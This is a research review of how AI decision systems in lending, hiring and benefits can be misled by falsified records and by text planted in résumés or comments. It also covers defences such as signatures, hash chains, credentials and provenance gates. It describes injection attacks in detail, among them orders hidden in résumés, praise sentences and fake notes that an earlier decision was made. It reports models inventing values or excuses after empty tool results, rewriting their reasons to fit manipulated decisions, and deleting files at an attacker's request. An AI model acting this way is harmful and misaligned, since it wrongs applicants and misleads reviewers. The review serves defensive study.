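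Telling the agent to verify its first answer added little. When a tool returned false data once, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 89% of 118 tasks in a single attempt and on 100% when it tried again from scratch. When it was also given its first answer and told to check it, the success rate was 90%. That figure may be too low, because on 20 of the tasks that Tao and Yin had people grade, the instruction did as well as a fresh attempt.

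On arithmetic problems, an agent can also recover from false data by working out the answer itself. In *When Tools Lie* (2026), Claude Haiku and the larger Claude Sonnet got every maths problem right when their tools returned correct results. When the tools returned false results, Haiku got 72.4% right and Sonnet 81.5%. Each score comes from fewer than 32 attempts.

The ICML study's results on silence match those of Yang and colleagues. In 54.8% of its runs, the agent reached the correct answer without acknowledging that the earlier evidence had been wrong. These silent recoveries made up nearly two-thirds of all recoveries. Agents often noticed missing or irrelevant evidence but usually missed false evidence that read well. A silent recovery gives the user a correct answer but leaves the false data in place for the next case. For example, a lender would not learn that its payroll feed had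 returned a wrong figure.

Recovery of this kind would help against a tool that fails now and then. A falsified record is more like the repeated lie. If someone has changed an applicant's income to $4,200 in the database, the model will read $4,200 every time it checks. Only a source the falsifier couldn't change would help, and the model would then have to choose which of the two to rely on.

### What a model can know about one applicant

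Most of these tests use facts that the model could have learned in training or could work out, such as who the German chancellor is, how risky Tesla shares are, or what 12 times 40 is. No model learns an individual loan applicant's income from its training text. If a tool gives the ratio of $1,240 to $4,200 as 40%, the model can recalculate the ratio and find the error, but it cannot recalculate the applicant's income.

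The results suggest that models do worse when they know less about the subject. In search, they adopted false information least often for facts that never change and most often for facts that change quickly. In summaries, they adopted it more often for papers published after their training than for earlier ones.

The test closest to a case where a model can't check an applicant's income used multiple-choice questions about long documents. The model couldn't see the document and relied on a second model's report of it. It answered correctly 99.2% of the time when the report was honest. When one decisive sentence in the report was false, it chose the wrong answer that sentence supported 94.7% of the time. This is hardly a failure of judgement, because the model had little else to go on. Likewise, a model that reads an income of $4,200 and nothing that contradicts it should use that figure.

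A model might still use general knowledge to flag some lies, such as a claim that a part-time cashier earns $20,000 a month. But incomes of $3,100 and $4,200 are both ordinary, and a forger who knows the lending limit doesn't need to claim an implausible amount. It is harder to determine how confident a model should be in a recommendation when its inputs may be false.

Models can also make up a value when a record is missing. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi, 2026) tested this with 1,024 requests for information from organisations' internal systems, which a model cannot know. The tool never returned a usable value. When it reported an error, the models never gave a dishonest answer. When it reported success but the value was empty, cut off, out of date or otherwise unusable, as many as 45.3% of answers were dishonest. In those answers, the models either stated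 a value that the data couldn't support or invented a reason for not answering. A lender can prevent much of this by making sure that a payroll feed returns an error when it has no figure for an applicant.

None of these experiments measures how a falsified entry in a credit, hiring or benefits database changes a decision about a person. Roy and colleagues measured how extra lines on a résumé affect its score, but that doesn't show whether a model can tell a false line from a true one.

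The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run with invented loan applications like the example. Researchers would set each applicant's true income and falsify the entry that the model looks up, raising it past the limit in some files and lowering it in others. Some files would contain nothing to contradict the false figure. Others would include bank deposits that match only the true one, or a second wage report copied from the falsified entry. Researchers could then count how many decisions changed and how often the model warned the reviewer.

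Most of the files in a test should be genuine, as they would be at a real lender, and some should contain innocent oddities such as a recent pay rise or a second job. Otherwise a model that doubted everyone would get a perfect score. Yang and colleagues did measure accuracy on genuine data, but a wrong answer to a trivia question does much less harm than wrongly doubting someone's income.

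## Can someone who writes one field choose the decision?

People who write part of their own file can mislead a model with false data, and they can also try to steer its decision directly. Job applicants write their résumés, benefit claimants describe their circumstances and customers write complaints. Any of them can add an instruction to the model, praise for themselves or an argument about how to read the facts. At least some models resist instructions more easily than praise or argument. No way of formatting the text can show whether a plainly written claim is true.

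### Orders inside résumés

The hiring audit by Roy and colleagues, which used 210 invented résumés for 14 jobs and six ways of asking for a judgement, also tested whether instructions in a résumé could determine its result. The researchers told four models to shortlist only candidates who met every mandatory requirement, then planted instructions at the top, middle or end of the résumés. These instructions ordered the model to shortlist the candidate, claimed that the employer had already waived the requirements, or told the model to accept weaker evidence than the rules allowed.

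When the prompt did nothing to separate the résumé from the employer's instructions, three of the four models often obeyed instructions written in the résumé. The researchers then added a warning that the résumé was evidence and could not change the rules. In some tests they also replaced every space in the résumé with a symbol to mark the whole text as the applicant's. Roy and colleagues report that measures like these cut the rate of obedience from about 96% to under 6%.

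That drop does not apply to every model. GPT-OSS-120B followed none of the planted instructions once the prompt included the warning, even without the symbols. MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro followed far fewer when the prompt had both, but Nemotron-3-Ultra kept following them. An employer therefore has to test the defence on the model it uses. The researchers did not test applicants who rewrite their text after a failure, so a determined applicant might succeed more often than these rates suggest. They also did not check whether the symbols make a model assess honest résumés less accurately.

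Staff can also influence the model through the box where they type requests. When the prompt did not specify who could grant exceptions, the models complied 65% of the time with an unauthorised user who asked them to drop a requirement and shortlist a candidate. Compliance fell to 6% when the prompt set out what each user was allowed to do, and to about 1% when it also marked the user's words. The hiring software supplied the user's identity separately, so users who merely claimed to be administrators rarely succeeded.

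The models still followed requests from real administrators, three of the four every time. A model that refused everyone would be secure but would block legitimate exceptions. But these controls are only text in a prompt, which a model can disregard. Roy and colleagues say the hiring software itself has to enforce permissions for actions that matter.

### Reasons that no longer fit the decision

A recruiter might hope to spot a successful order by reading the model's reasons. Roy and colleagues examined 2,191 cases in which the model's original decision was the opposite of what the attacker wanted. The attacks reversed 93 of these decisions, and the justification had a new problem in all 93. In one, the model switched from rejecting a candidate to shortlisting them and changed a requirement from "not met" to "met", although the candidate's qualifications were the same.

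Only 8 of the 2,098 unchanged decisions had a new problem. The design of the test makes this contrast with the changed decisions nearly inevitable. If the qualifications stay the same and the original decision was right, the reasons for the opposite decision must either misdescribe the résumé or contradict the decision.

Software could catch a contradiction, such as a shortlisted candidate with a mandatory requirement marked "not met". It would miss the example above, where the false reasons support the false decision. To catch that, someone has to compare the reasons with the résumé, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

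### Praise and rankings

Applicants don't need to give a model orders to influence its decision. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, had two models rank ten invented résumés for an IT support job. The one sentence they added to a résumé either praised the candidate without mentioning a new qualification or ordered the model to rate the candidate above the others.

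When all ten candidates had the same experience, praise moved a résumé up 4.2 places on average with DeepSeek-V3.2, about as far as the order did. With GPT-4o-mini, praise moved it up only 0.6 places and the order 2.4. Both models are now old, and the experiment covered only one job, so these figures are a better guide to how the trick works than to its effect today.

In another pool, five candidates had ten years of experience and five had five years. Baxi and colleagues conclude that the added text occasionally lets a weaker candidate outrank a stronger one. This seems to have happened much more often when DeepSeek was given the order, which raised weaker candidates by 6.5 places on average. If they normally filled the bottom half of the ranking, their average place was eighth, so the order moved them to about first or second. Praise raised them three places on average, but did not raise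 them in more than half of the rounds.

The benefit shrinks as more applicants cheat. With DeepSeek, it was close to zero once about 80% of the résumés contained the extra sentence, because those résumés were competing with each other for the top places. Only about 1% of real résumés contain hidden text, so an applicant who cheats will usually compete with honest ones. This harms the honest applicants, because a résumé that climbs four places pushes four others down by one place each.

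A ranking can also go wrong without cheating. When Roy and colleagues showed four models two résumés at a time, all four picked the stronger one more often when it came second. When the weaker one came second, Nemotron and DeepSeek chose it more than half the time.

An employer can limit the damage by having a model read and score each résumé separately. An instruction in one résumé can then still raise that candidate's score, but it can't lower anyone else's. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) lists this approach, called map-reduce, as one of the designs suitable for résumé screening.

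### Filtering the text or fencing it off

An employer can also try to remove suspicious text before the model reads it. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) compared this with putting the résumé in a marked-off block that the prompt labels as data. The filters removed text a human reader could not see, invisible characters and phrases that resembled instructions. The test set had 104 invented documents, 72 of which contained instructions to the screener.

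Every attack worked without a defence. With all the filters on, 16.7% still worked, because the attackers had reworded their instructions to avoid the phrases the filter looked for. With the fenced-off block and no filters, none worked.

That last result comes from an assumption, because Barach's screener was a simple program written to follow instructions outside the block and ignore those inside it. A real model might follow both, as Nemotron did in the hiring audit. Barach acknowledges this and claims only that separation beats filtering, but even that depends on the model. If a model followed a third of the instructions inside the block, the filters would have done better.

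Filtering out all invisible text also removes hidden skill lists, which the model would still receive as evidence if the résumé were only fenced off in a separate block. Barach's detector raised no false alarms on 32 honest résumés, but that is too few to rule out a false alarm rate of up to about 9%.

Neither method helps against an invented degree written in ordinary, visible text. Barach excludes such claims from the study because they are a question of truthfulness and the model is meant to read them.

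### Why a fixed set of answers seemed safe

Typed decision models appeared to solve the problem of planted orders because they can return only an option, a score or a probability, so an attacker cannot make them write text that misleads the next program. The developer of Jev, one such model, also trains it to attach a confidence value to its answers, which, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), helps software decide when to act and when to defer. In one early test cited by Wang and colleagues, explicit orders steered only 1.8% of Jev's decisions to the answer the attacker wanted.

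But "approve" and "refuse" are both permitted answers, and an attacker only needs to get the wrong one. Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *JevBreak*, measured how often this is possible. They work for the security vendor Enkrypt AI, which has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses. They took 240 records from 16 tasks, such as sending a complaint to the right team or classifying a contract clause, and added text to the end of one field without changing the question, the options or anything else.

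For each record, the researchers tried to make the model give each wrong answer in turn. They counted only records that the model had judged correctly before the attack. The last column of the table shows how often they could get every wrong answer from the same record.

| Model | Correct before the attack | Attempts that got the chosen wrong answer | Records where every wrong answer was reachable |
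|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jev 1.14 | 99.2% | 31.6% | 20.2% |
| Jev 1.13 | 98.3% | 36.6% | 21.9% |
| strands-2B | 90.4% | 57.3% | 39.6% |
| clef | 95.4% | 69.1% | 37.6% |
| decider-4b | 90.8% | 78.9% | 58.5% |
| gpt-6-luna | 95.0% | 88.2% | 77.2% |
| GLiNER2.5 | 65.0% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it resists attacks. Clef and gpt-6-luna were almost equally accurate, but the attacks worked much more often on gpt-6-luna. Records with only two possible answers most resemble a decision to approve or refuse a loan. On these, the researchers got Jev 1.14 to give the wrong answer for 8 of 30 records, and gpt-6-luna for 27 of 28.

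The attackers could try many versions of the text and see the model's probabilities after each one. A job applicant normally gets one attempt and sees no probabilities, so the fixed texts that the researchers tried once each give a better estimate of an applicant's chances. Those texts got the chosen answer in 6.3% to 33.1% of cases, depending on the model. But an applicant who knew which model the employer used could practice on it first, because several of these models are available to anyone who pays.

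A false note that somebody had already decided the case worked on gpt-6-luna 68.2% of the time, compared with 1.2% for a plain order. Models that read case files have good reason to take earlier decisions into account, and nothing in the text shows that this one is invented. A developer who tested gpt-6-luna only with plain orders would conclude that it is almost immune. The models Roy and colleagues tested mostly resisted users' false claims of authority, perhaps because the prompt told them who had permission, but those were different models facing different attacks.

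### Confidence and the type of question

A common safeguard is to send uncertain decisions to a person. Birur and colleagues tested a rule that automatically accepted answers with a probability of at least 85%. On four of the models, including both versions of Jev, they could change only 0.3% to 4.9% of the automatically accepted decisions to a wrong answer that also had a probability above 85%. The figure was about 20% on gpt-6-luna and nearly 90% on GLiNER2.5.

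Even when an attack failed to change the answer, it usually pushed the probability below 85%. Someone who couldn't get the decision they wanted could therefore still overload reviewers with doubtful cases, and a busy reviewer is more likely to miss the important ones.

It also isn't clear that fixed answers make a model safer than ordinary chat. Attacks on gpt-6-luna worked 88.2% of the time through its fixed-answer interface, 76.5% through chat, and 59.9% through chat when the model reasoned at length first. The two interfaces differed in several other ways, so the fixed answers may not have caused the gap.

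How clearly the evidence settles the answer seems to matter more. When Jev decided which team should handle a complaint, attacks worked less than a tenth of the time. When the task was to pick the file that a software fix had changed, attacks succeeded 83% to 100% of the time across all the models. Several files could plausibly be right, so the added text didn't have to contradict anything. Judging whether a candidate suits a job is probably closer to the second task.

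None of the 16 tasks came from hiring, credit or benefits, but another research group got similar results on different tasks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) added text to customer requests in *Hidden Risks of Jev*, and they also recommend separating trusted material from what users write.

### Changing a decision without adding a fact

A model may be right to approve a loan after the applicant adds a note about a second job, so a changed decision isn't necessarily wrong. Many earlier attacks on typed decision models also used invented facts, which makes it hard to tell whether the model was manipulated or just relied on a false statement.

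Wang and colleagues avoided this by allowing only comments that added no facts about the case. The comments could reinterpret the record or argue for a different reading of the question, and each carried a label identifying it as an outside comment. The facts and the rule did not change, so if the original decision was right, the opposite decision had to be wrong.

Jev judged 216 of the test cases correctly before the attack, and the comments reversed 75 of those decisions (34.7%). A separate check found no added facts in 65 of the 75. On five other typed decision models, the comments reversed 47% to 67% of correct decisions. Two human judges reviewed 30 of the successful attacks and never both found a new fact in the same one.

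Jev was most vulnerable when it made a judgement about a long story, where comments that passed the check reversed 59.7% of its correct decisions, compared with 17.6% for yes-or-no questions. This fits the results on complaints and software fixes, since a comment can influence the answer more when the evidence is open to interpretation.

The defences that work against orders were much less effective here. Wang and colleagues tried telling Jev that the comments were unverified opinions, marking the comments as the hiring audit did, and repeating the question after them. These measures stopped only 41% to 57% of otherwise successful attacks. Which defence worked best varied by model, and all gave weaker protection when attackers could adapt their comments to them. Such defences have little to detect in a comment that gives no orders and is openly labelled as an opinion.

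### The Provenance Gate

Wang and colleagues' solution, the Provenance Gate, never tries to judge whether a comment is honest. It needs to know only who wrote each entry, which it uses as follows:

1. The program asks the model for a decision based on the record and any entries from authorised sources. This is the trusted decision.
2. It asks for a decision again with the outside comments included.
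3. If the two decisions differ, the outside comments must have caused the difference. The program keeps the trusted decision and reports the attempted change.
4. If an authorised entry has changed the original decision, the model also has to say whether that entry altered the facts or the rule itself. The program accepts the change if the model thinks it more likely than not that only the facts changed. Otherwise, a person decides.

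A person also decides when the trusted answer falls exactly on the boundary between two options.

This check needs to run even when the decision stays the same. Suppose a lender has approved the loan in the example based on an income of $4,200, and the employer, an authorised source, then corrects the figure to $3,100. The loan should now be refused. If the applicant adds a comment that causes the model to keep approving it, the decision doesn't change, so a check triggered only by changes would not run. The gate avoids this because it always works out the decision without the comment, which here is a refusal.

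The guarantee holds because the gate's output depends only on the original decision, the trusted decision and the answer about whether the rule has changed. The model produces all three without seeing any outside comments, so the content of those comments can't affect the output, even if whoever wrote them knows exactly how the gate works.

This guarantee holds only if the model gives the same answer whenever it reads the same input, which Jev does approximately, and the program labels the source of each entry correctly. Even then, the gate can return a wrong decision if the model misjudges the authorised material or an authorised source lies.

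The gate usually needs at most one extra query, because most applications will already have requested a decision before and after the comments arrived. If no authorised source has added anything, it needs no extra query, because the trusted decision is the same as the original one.

The gate blocked all 300 successful attacks that Wang and colleagues replayed on six models. This follows from the gate's design, so it is weak evidence of anything else. A more useful test was whether the gate lets legitimate changes through. In 18 small cases where an authorised source changed a fact, the gate accepted every change with Jev. With the smallest model, it wrongly held back 45.5% of the changes because the model misclassified new facts as new rules.

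In effect, the gate leaves outside comments out of the decision and raises an alarm when they would have affected it. This applies to honest comments too. For example, a UK pensioner might write to say that years are missing from their National Insurance record. If the pensioner is not an authorised source, the gate will hold back a correction that should have raised their pension. Wang and colleagues suggest passing such comments to an authorised reviewer. The pensioner then depends on whether and how soon the reviewer reads the comment.

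### When the applicant's text is the evidence

The gate works only if there is still something to base a decision on after the outside text is removed. Without the résumé, an employer would have only the job description, so it would have to treat the résumé as the record. The gate would then let through everything in the résumé, including any instructions and praise. Wang and colleagues exclude text that someone has slipped into the record from the gate's scope.

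Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustJev*, tried to protect decisions in which the untrusted text has to stay. Their typed decision model first scores each option using only the organisation's rules, without the evidence. It then reads the evidence and adjusts the scores, but only within a limit:

final score = score from the rules + adjustment from the evidence, where the adjustment is between −β and β

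The evidence can raise or lower an option's score by at most β. The model sets β from the rules and the options, so the evidence can't increase it. Suppose that, under the rules alone, "refuse" scores m higher than "approve". The evidence can lower the score for "refuse" by β and raise the score for "approve" by β, so it can close a gap of at most 2β. If m is greater than 2β, nothing in the evidence can change the decision.

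This guarantee covered every test case that the rules alone settled, but none that needed facts. Decisions about résumés and loan applications always need facts. The 36% rule supports neither approval nor refusal until the model has the applicant's income, so the decision must be able to depend on the evidence.

In those cases, protection comes from training. Xu and colleagues used pairs of inputs to train the model to keep its answer when someone added an order and to change it when a relevant fact changed. In their main test of authorisation rules, the model under attack correctly decided 99.2% of the cases that needed facts. In a tougher test with 32 different attacks on each case, it withstood all 32 in 95.8% of cases, compared with 81.0% for the next best model.

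These are good results, but none of the attacks changed the facts in the record. Training a model to respond to changes in income also trains it to respond to false income figures.

Another option is to extract the facts into fields and let ordinary software apply the rule. Praise would have no field to go in, and no model would need to do the arithmetic. Xu and colleagues tested something like this on industrial alerts, adding text to make serious alerts look routine or routine ones look serious. The method classified only 61.6% of the attacked alerts correctly, compared with 97.7% for their model and 92.6% for Jev, because the added text corrupted the extracted facts. It took less than a hundredth of a millisecond per alert, so it evidently did not use a language model to extract the facts, and a method that did might do better.

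### The loan example under the gate

The gate works better for a loan application than for a résumé, because the lender has a second source for the deciding fact, the applicant's income. If the lender authorises the payroll feed, but not the applicant, to supply this figure, the trusted decision uses the feed's $3,100 and is a refusal. If adding the applicant's claim of $4,200 changed the model's decision to an approval, the gate would hold the change and report it, without anyone having to recognise the claim as false.

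The gate would also hold back a true claim if the employer had under-reported the wages. If the lender authorised both sources, the gate would let both figures through, and the model would have to choose between them.

A self-employed applicant may have no payroll feed. Like an employer reading a résumé, the lender would then be relying on the person who wants the loan for the income figure, unless it can find out more about where that figure came from.

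## How can a system check where a record came from?

A lender that doubts a payslip can look for evidence that the employer wrote it, or ask the employer. Both are ways to check the record's provenance, meaning who wrote it, when, and who has handled it since. These checks can expose a forged payslip without anyone having to judge whether $4,200 a month is plausible.

### Digital signatures

A digital signature is a code that only the signer can produce but anyone can check. An employer that signs payslips has two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. To sign a payslip, the payroll software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the text that changes if even one character does. It then combines the hash with the private key to make the signature. A lender's software hashes the payslip it received and uses the public key to test whether the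 signature matches. If the applicant has changed $3,100 to $4,200, the test fails.

The lender also has to know that the public key belongs to a real employer. An applicant who invents an employer can create a pair of keys and sign a payslip that passes the test. The lender therefore needs a list of genuine employers' keys, and someone has to control who is added to it. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) makes the same point about companies that run AI agents: if anyone can join the list, impostors look the same as legitimate companies.

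A payslip with a genuine signature can also be out of date. If the applicant earned $4,200 until a recent pay cut, the signature on an older payslip is still valid. The signed text therefore needs a date, and the lender has to reject payslips that are too old.

Some systems instead use a message authentication code, for which the writer and the checker share one secret key. This works well inside an organisation but is less useful in a dispute. A benefit claimant who kept a digitally signed copy of last year's file could show a court what the agency had written, but if the file carried only an authentication code, the agency could reply that anyone with the key might have made the code.

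### A log that exposes later edits

Leong (2026) points out in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* that separate signatures on each record cannot reveal that someone has deleted one. A hash chain helps by making each entry's fingerprint depend on the one before it.

Suppose an employer logs a worker's wage each month. To make each fingerprint, it multiplies the previous one by 7, adds the wage and keeps the last three digits. The first calculation starts from 0. A clerk later changes February's wage to $4,200:

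| Month | Original wage | Original fingerprint | Altered wage | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| January | $3,100 | 100 | $3,100 | 100 |
| February | $3,100 | 800 | $4,200 | 900 |
| March | $3,100 | 700 | $3,100 | 400 |

March's wage is the same in both versions, but its fingerprint changes because it depends on February's. If the clerk changes only the wage, the wage no longer matches the stored fingerprint of 800. If the clerk also replaces the later fingerprints, the log is consistent again, and only someone who kept the old final value of 700 can detect the change. The employer therefore has to send the latest fingerprint regularly to someone its staff don't control, such as an outside auditor. That copy would also reveal a missing March entry, which the log alone would not, because January and February still form a valid chain.

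This formula is too simple for real use, because the clerk could restore the final 700 by also raising March's wage to $3,400 (900 × 7 + 3,400 = 9,700). Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same fingerprint.

To check a chain, a system has to recalculate every entry's fingerprint. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, is quicker for checking one entry in a long log. It combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one fingerprint is left at the top. Changing any entry changes the top fingerprint. A lender that has the top fingerprint could check one wage in a log of a million entries using about 20 other fingerprints, without receiving anyone else's wage.

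### Signed diplomas and digital wallets

A verifiable credential, such as a diploma, is a signed set of claims about a person or thing. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes web standards, describes an issuer, a holder and a verifier in its *First Public Working Draft* of the latest version of the specification. For a diploma, these are the university, the graduate and the employer.

A university digitally signs a statement that a graduate holds a particular degree, and the graduate stores it in a digital wallet, usually a phone app. When the graduate applies for a job, the employer's software checks the signature, the expiry date and whether the university has withdrawn the degree. It also has to check that the applicant is the person the statement describes. The employer can do all this without the university learning that the graduate is looking for a job.

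An applicant who invents a degree can't produce the university's digital signature. But a company that sells worthless degrees can sign them too, so the employer still needs to know which issuers to trust.

The standards are fairly mature. Version 2.0 of the credential format became a W3C standard in May 2025 (Biometric Update, *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard*). W3C published the first draft of version 2.1 in April 2026, and in August it published a draft guide to the whole family of standards, *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.1* (Alkhraishi, Andrieu and colleagues, 2026). The guide covers new draft specifications for preventing forgery and for recognised entities, according to CADE's *W3C publishes updated overview of verifiable credentials ecosystem*. The specification for recognised entities could help employers identify genuine universities.

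Adoption is much further behind. Every EU member state has to offer residents a digital wallet by 2026, under a regulation in force since May 2024, according to the European Commission's *New round of EU Digital Identity Wallet implementing regulations adopted*. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* quotes the EU's cybersecurity agency as writing in early 2026 that no country had deployed or certified one. By mid-September, three of the 27 countries had delivered a wallet, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026).

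The deadline for the EU digital identity wallet is 24 December. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reported on 2 December that a senior Latvian official expected almost no country to meet it. The official may have been using a stricter test of readiness than Euronews, because the Commission is still writing the certification requirements. The wallet will store identity cards, driving licences, disability certificates and education records, and state registers will confirm what the holder is entitled to. Payslips and tax records are not listed, so the wallet may help employers check diplomas sooner than it helps lenders check incomes.

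Nigeria has fully digitised the verification of academic credentials, according to Macdonald (2026) in *Nigeria fully digitizes academic credential verification*.

### Asking the source directly

A lender can get an applicant's income figure directly from a payroll company or tax office, normally with the applicant's consent, so it doesn't have to rely on payslips or other documents that could be forged. Fannie Mae's optional income check works roughly like this.

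A direct query has two other advantages over a credential. It returns the current value, whereas a credential contains the value at the time of signing. It also gives the applicant less control over what the lender sees. An applicant can show only favourable credentials and withhold one that records a debt, but can't stop a credit bureau from reporting that debt.

The drawbacks are that the source has to be available and may learn more than the applicant would like. A query to an employer, for example, could reveal that a worker is trying to borrow money. The lender also has to match the applicant to the right person in the source's files, or it will get an accurate record of someone else.

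Credentials can also threaten privacy. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), a draft of the current standard, warns that credentials machines can read easily could help others combine data about a person from different sources. Some of its examples use zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. In principle, the loan applicant could prove an income of at least $3,445 without disclosing the exact amount.

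### Receipts for what a tool returned

If a language model makes the query, its output might misstate the answer or describe a query that never happened. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that checks for this.

The program that runs the model makes each tool call itself and creates a receipt. The receipt contains the tool's name, the time, hashes of the request and the result, and a few facts taken from the result. The program adds a message authentication code using a key that the model never sees. The model must cite a receipt for each factual claim in its answer, and the program compares the claim with the receipt. The check fails if the payroll tool returned $3,100 and the model writes $4,200, or if the model made up the query, because then no receipt exists.

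Basu tested the system on 1,800 invented answers in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. It caught 91% of the errors, raised false alarms on 4% of the correct answers, and added about 12 milliseconds per answer. It was best at catching references to tool calls that never happened (94.2%) and weaker on inferences that the model presented as facts (82.3%). Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler than planted ones.

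Basu writes that changing the recorded number of results would invalidate a receipt's code, but the published formula for the code doesn't include that number or the extracted facts. An intruder who could edit stored receipts might therefore change the number or the facts undetected, unless the program extracted them again from the original result.

A more basic limitation is that a tool gets a valid receipt even when it returns false data. NabaOS labels the best-supported answers "Fully Verified", and 98.7% of the claims in them were correct. Most of the errors came from tools that had returned wrong data. Wrong data would cause a larger share of the errors where someone had falsified the records. A reviewer who saw "Fully Verified" next to an income of $4,200 might have less reason to check it.

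### Signatures in a chain of agents

A lender's AI agent might pass the income check to an agent run by another company. If the result turned out to be false, the lender would want to prove which company had released it, and the company might want to prove that the lender had requested it.

Liu and Yu's system provides evidence for both. The software that runs each agent signs a hash of everything the agent releases, and the agent never holds the key. If an applicant manipulated the income-checking agent, the software would still sign its false report. The signature would show which company the report came from, but it wouldn't prevent the manipulation.

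Liu and Yu compared three ways of linking one company's records to another's. In a signed chain or tree, only the company that receives a task signs the link to the company that assigned it. If a lender asks a company to check incomes, a thief with that company's key could produce a false report and link it to a request the lender never made. In the third design, a co-signed graph, the lender must also sign the link, so the thief would need the lender's key too. The thief could still rewrite records that involve only the income-checking company.

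In tests, the software rejected all 27,000 altered records. Liu and Yu treat this as evidence that the code follows the design, since they chose the types of alteration themselves. On 30 tasks with a real language model, the co-signed version took an average of 813 milliseconds, compared with 771 without any signatures. A task can't go ahead unless the company that assigns it is online to co-sign.

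### A checker outside the model

A language model can't reliably tell whether a record is authentic. Leong explains that the developer's instructions, stored records and tool results all reach the model as one stream of text. An attacker who writes "authorised by payroll" in a record only adds text to that stream. Ordinary software can check each record's code before the model reads it, and discard any record that fails. The Provenance Gate, which depends on identifying who wrote each entry, could use a check like this.

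Leong tested such a checker in October 2026 for a revised version of a study that first appeared in August. The revision withdraws several of the original headline claims, and this test is part of the newer evidence. It used an AI assistant that could delete files. In 750 of the 1,350 trials, the checker received a bad record, with 150 of each type:

- a record with a code made using the wrong key
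- a record altered after signing
- a record 400 seconds old, when the limit was 300
- a record that the system had already accepted once
- plain text with no code

The checker rejected all 750 test cases. Leong describes this as a test that the software works as designed, and it doesn't measure how well the checker would resist an attacker who adapted to it. The checker applies fixed rules before any model runs, so repeating each type of case 150 times adds little evidence. Leong also didn't test what happens if someone steals the key, or whether an attacker could exploit differences between the text the checker approves and the text the model reads.

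In a separate set of attacks, the checker accepted a record dated ten minutes in the future because it calculated the record's age as a negative number, which was below the limit. Leong fixed the bug, but it shows how a system can fail even if its cryptography is sound.

The other 600 trials did reach a model. In 42 of them, a legitimate tool had signed a record containing an attacker's request to delete files that the assistant was allowed to delete. The assistant deleted files in 31 of the 42. The same could happen at a lender whose scanning software signs every document it reads. A forged payslip would get a valid signature showing who scanned it but not who wrote it.

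In another experiment, Leong measured how much it helps to keep unsigned text away from models. Across 37 models, the attacker's action succeeded 45.2% of the time on average. Replacing the unsigned text with a notice that verification had failed reduced this to 2.5%. The remaining cases came from models that acted on the harmless text around the notice.

### Who is entitled to say what

A valid signature can mislead a model that treats it as support for everything in a document. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, studied AI agents that choose between software packages by reading the publishers' descriptions. In 72 test cases, one publisher's description made a false claim about the rival package, such as that its developers had abandoned it. The agent chose the lying publisher's package every time. When the publisher's valid signature was attached, the agent chose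 it 69 times, and in 36 replies it gave the signature as a reason to believe the claim.

The signature showed that the publisher had written the description. It didn't show that the publisher was entitled to speak for its rival, which Louck and colleagues call standing. Under their rule, a claim by speaker s about subject u on matter p is allowed if:

s = u, or s is on the list of authorities for p

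Software can apply this rule without knowing whether the claim is true, but it has to enforce the rule. When the researchers only labelled each description as the publisher's own words, the agent still chose the lying publisher's package in all 72 cases. Adding a warning that nobody had checked the claims reduced this to 51, and deleting the sentence that made the false claim reduced it to 0. Deleting sentences changed 2.6% of the agent's choices between honest packages, while deleting whole descriptions changed 21.0%. On 13 other models, the false claim worked in half of the decisions, and deleting the sentence prevented about 90% of these successes.

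The rule needs to be stricter for loans, because it lets people say anything about themselves. Applied unchanged, it would let an applicant claim any income. A lender could instead decide who has standing for each kind of claim, as in this illustration:

| Claim | Who might have standing |
|---|---|
| Employer A pays this person $3,100 a month | Employer A; the tax office, if it receives wage reports |
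| This person has no other income | Perhaps the tax office, but not Employer A |
| This person has a degree from University B | University B |
| This person's disability has got worse | The person; a doctor who has examined them |

Separating the claims can also protect honest applicants. If someone earns $3,100 from Employer A and $1,100 from a second job, Employer A's payroll feed and the applicant's claim of $4,200 in total income are both correct. Employer A can vouch only for the wages it pays, so its report doesn't contradict the claim. A signed record from the second employer would confirm the other $1,100.

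Somebody still has to write the list of authorities. Louck and colleagues propose that the platform write and publish it so that others can audit it. They warn that if a software platform leaves independent security teams off its list, the check will delete genuine warnings about dangerous packages. Likewise, a benefits agency that listed only itself would exclude any evidence that its file was wrong.

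Applying the rule to ordinary prose is also unreliable. Louck and colleagues used two language models to look for claims about rivals in 600 pairs of real package and product descriptions. One model flagged 1.0% of the pairs and the other 0.7%, but they agreed on only two of the eight pairs that at least one of them flagged. Forms with a separate field for each fact would largely avoid this problem, but reference letters would not.

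### Authentic but false

Even a signed claim from a party with standing to make it can be false. W3C's 2024 draft warns that verifying a credential "does not imply the truth of claims" in it. An employer that under-reports wages can sign the lower figure, and the signature will pass every check. Querying the source directly would return the same false figure.

Insiders can also get valid signatures on false records if their job lets them create signed records. A clerk who takes a bribe to enter a false wage would get a valid signature on it. So would an agency whose leaders order false entries, as leaders did with the Social Security death file. Requiring signatures from two departments would make it harder for a clerk to act alone, but it wouldn't hinder someone who can give orders to both.

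Signatures can still discourage insiders by making lies easier to trace. A signed false wage report is evidence against the employer, which would struggle to claim that the applicant had altered it. If somebody discovers the true wage, the employer is then more likely to be the one penalized.

Genuine records can also sway a model through their wording. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* that defences that track where data comes from can control which actions an agent takes, but do not protect its judgement. Praise in a former employer's signed reference could therefore sway a hiring model, as praise in applicants' own résumés did, even if every fact in the reference is true.

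### People without signed records

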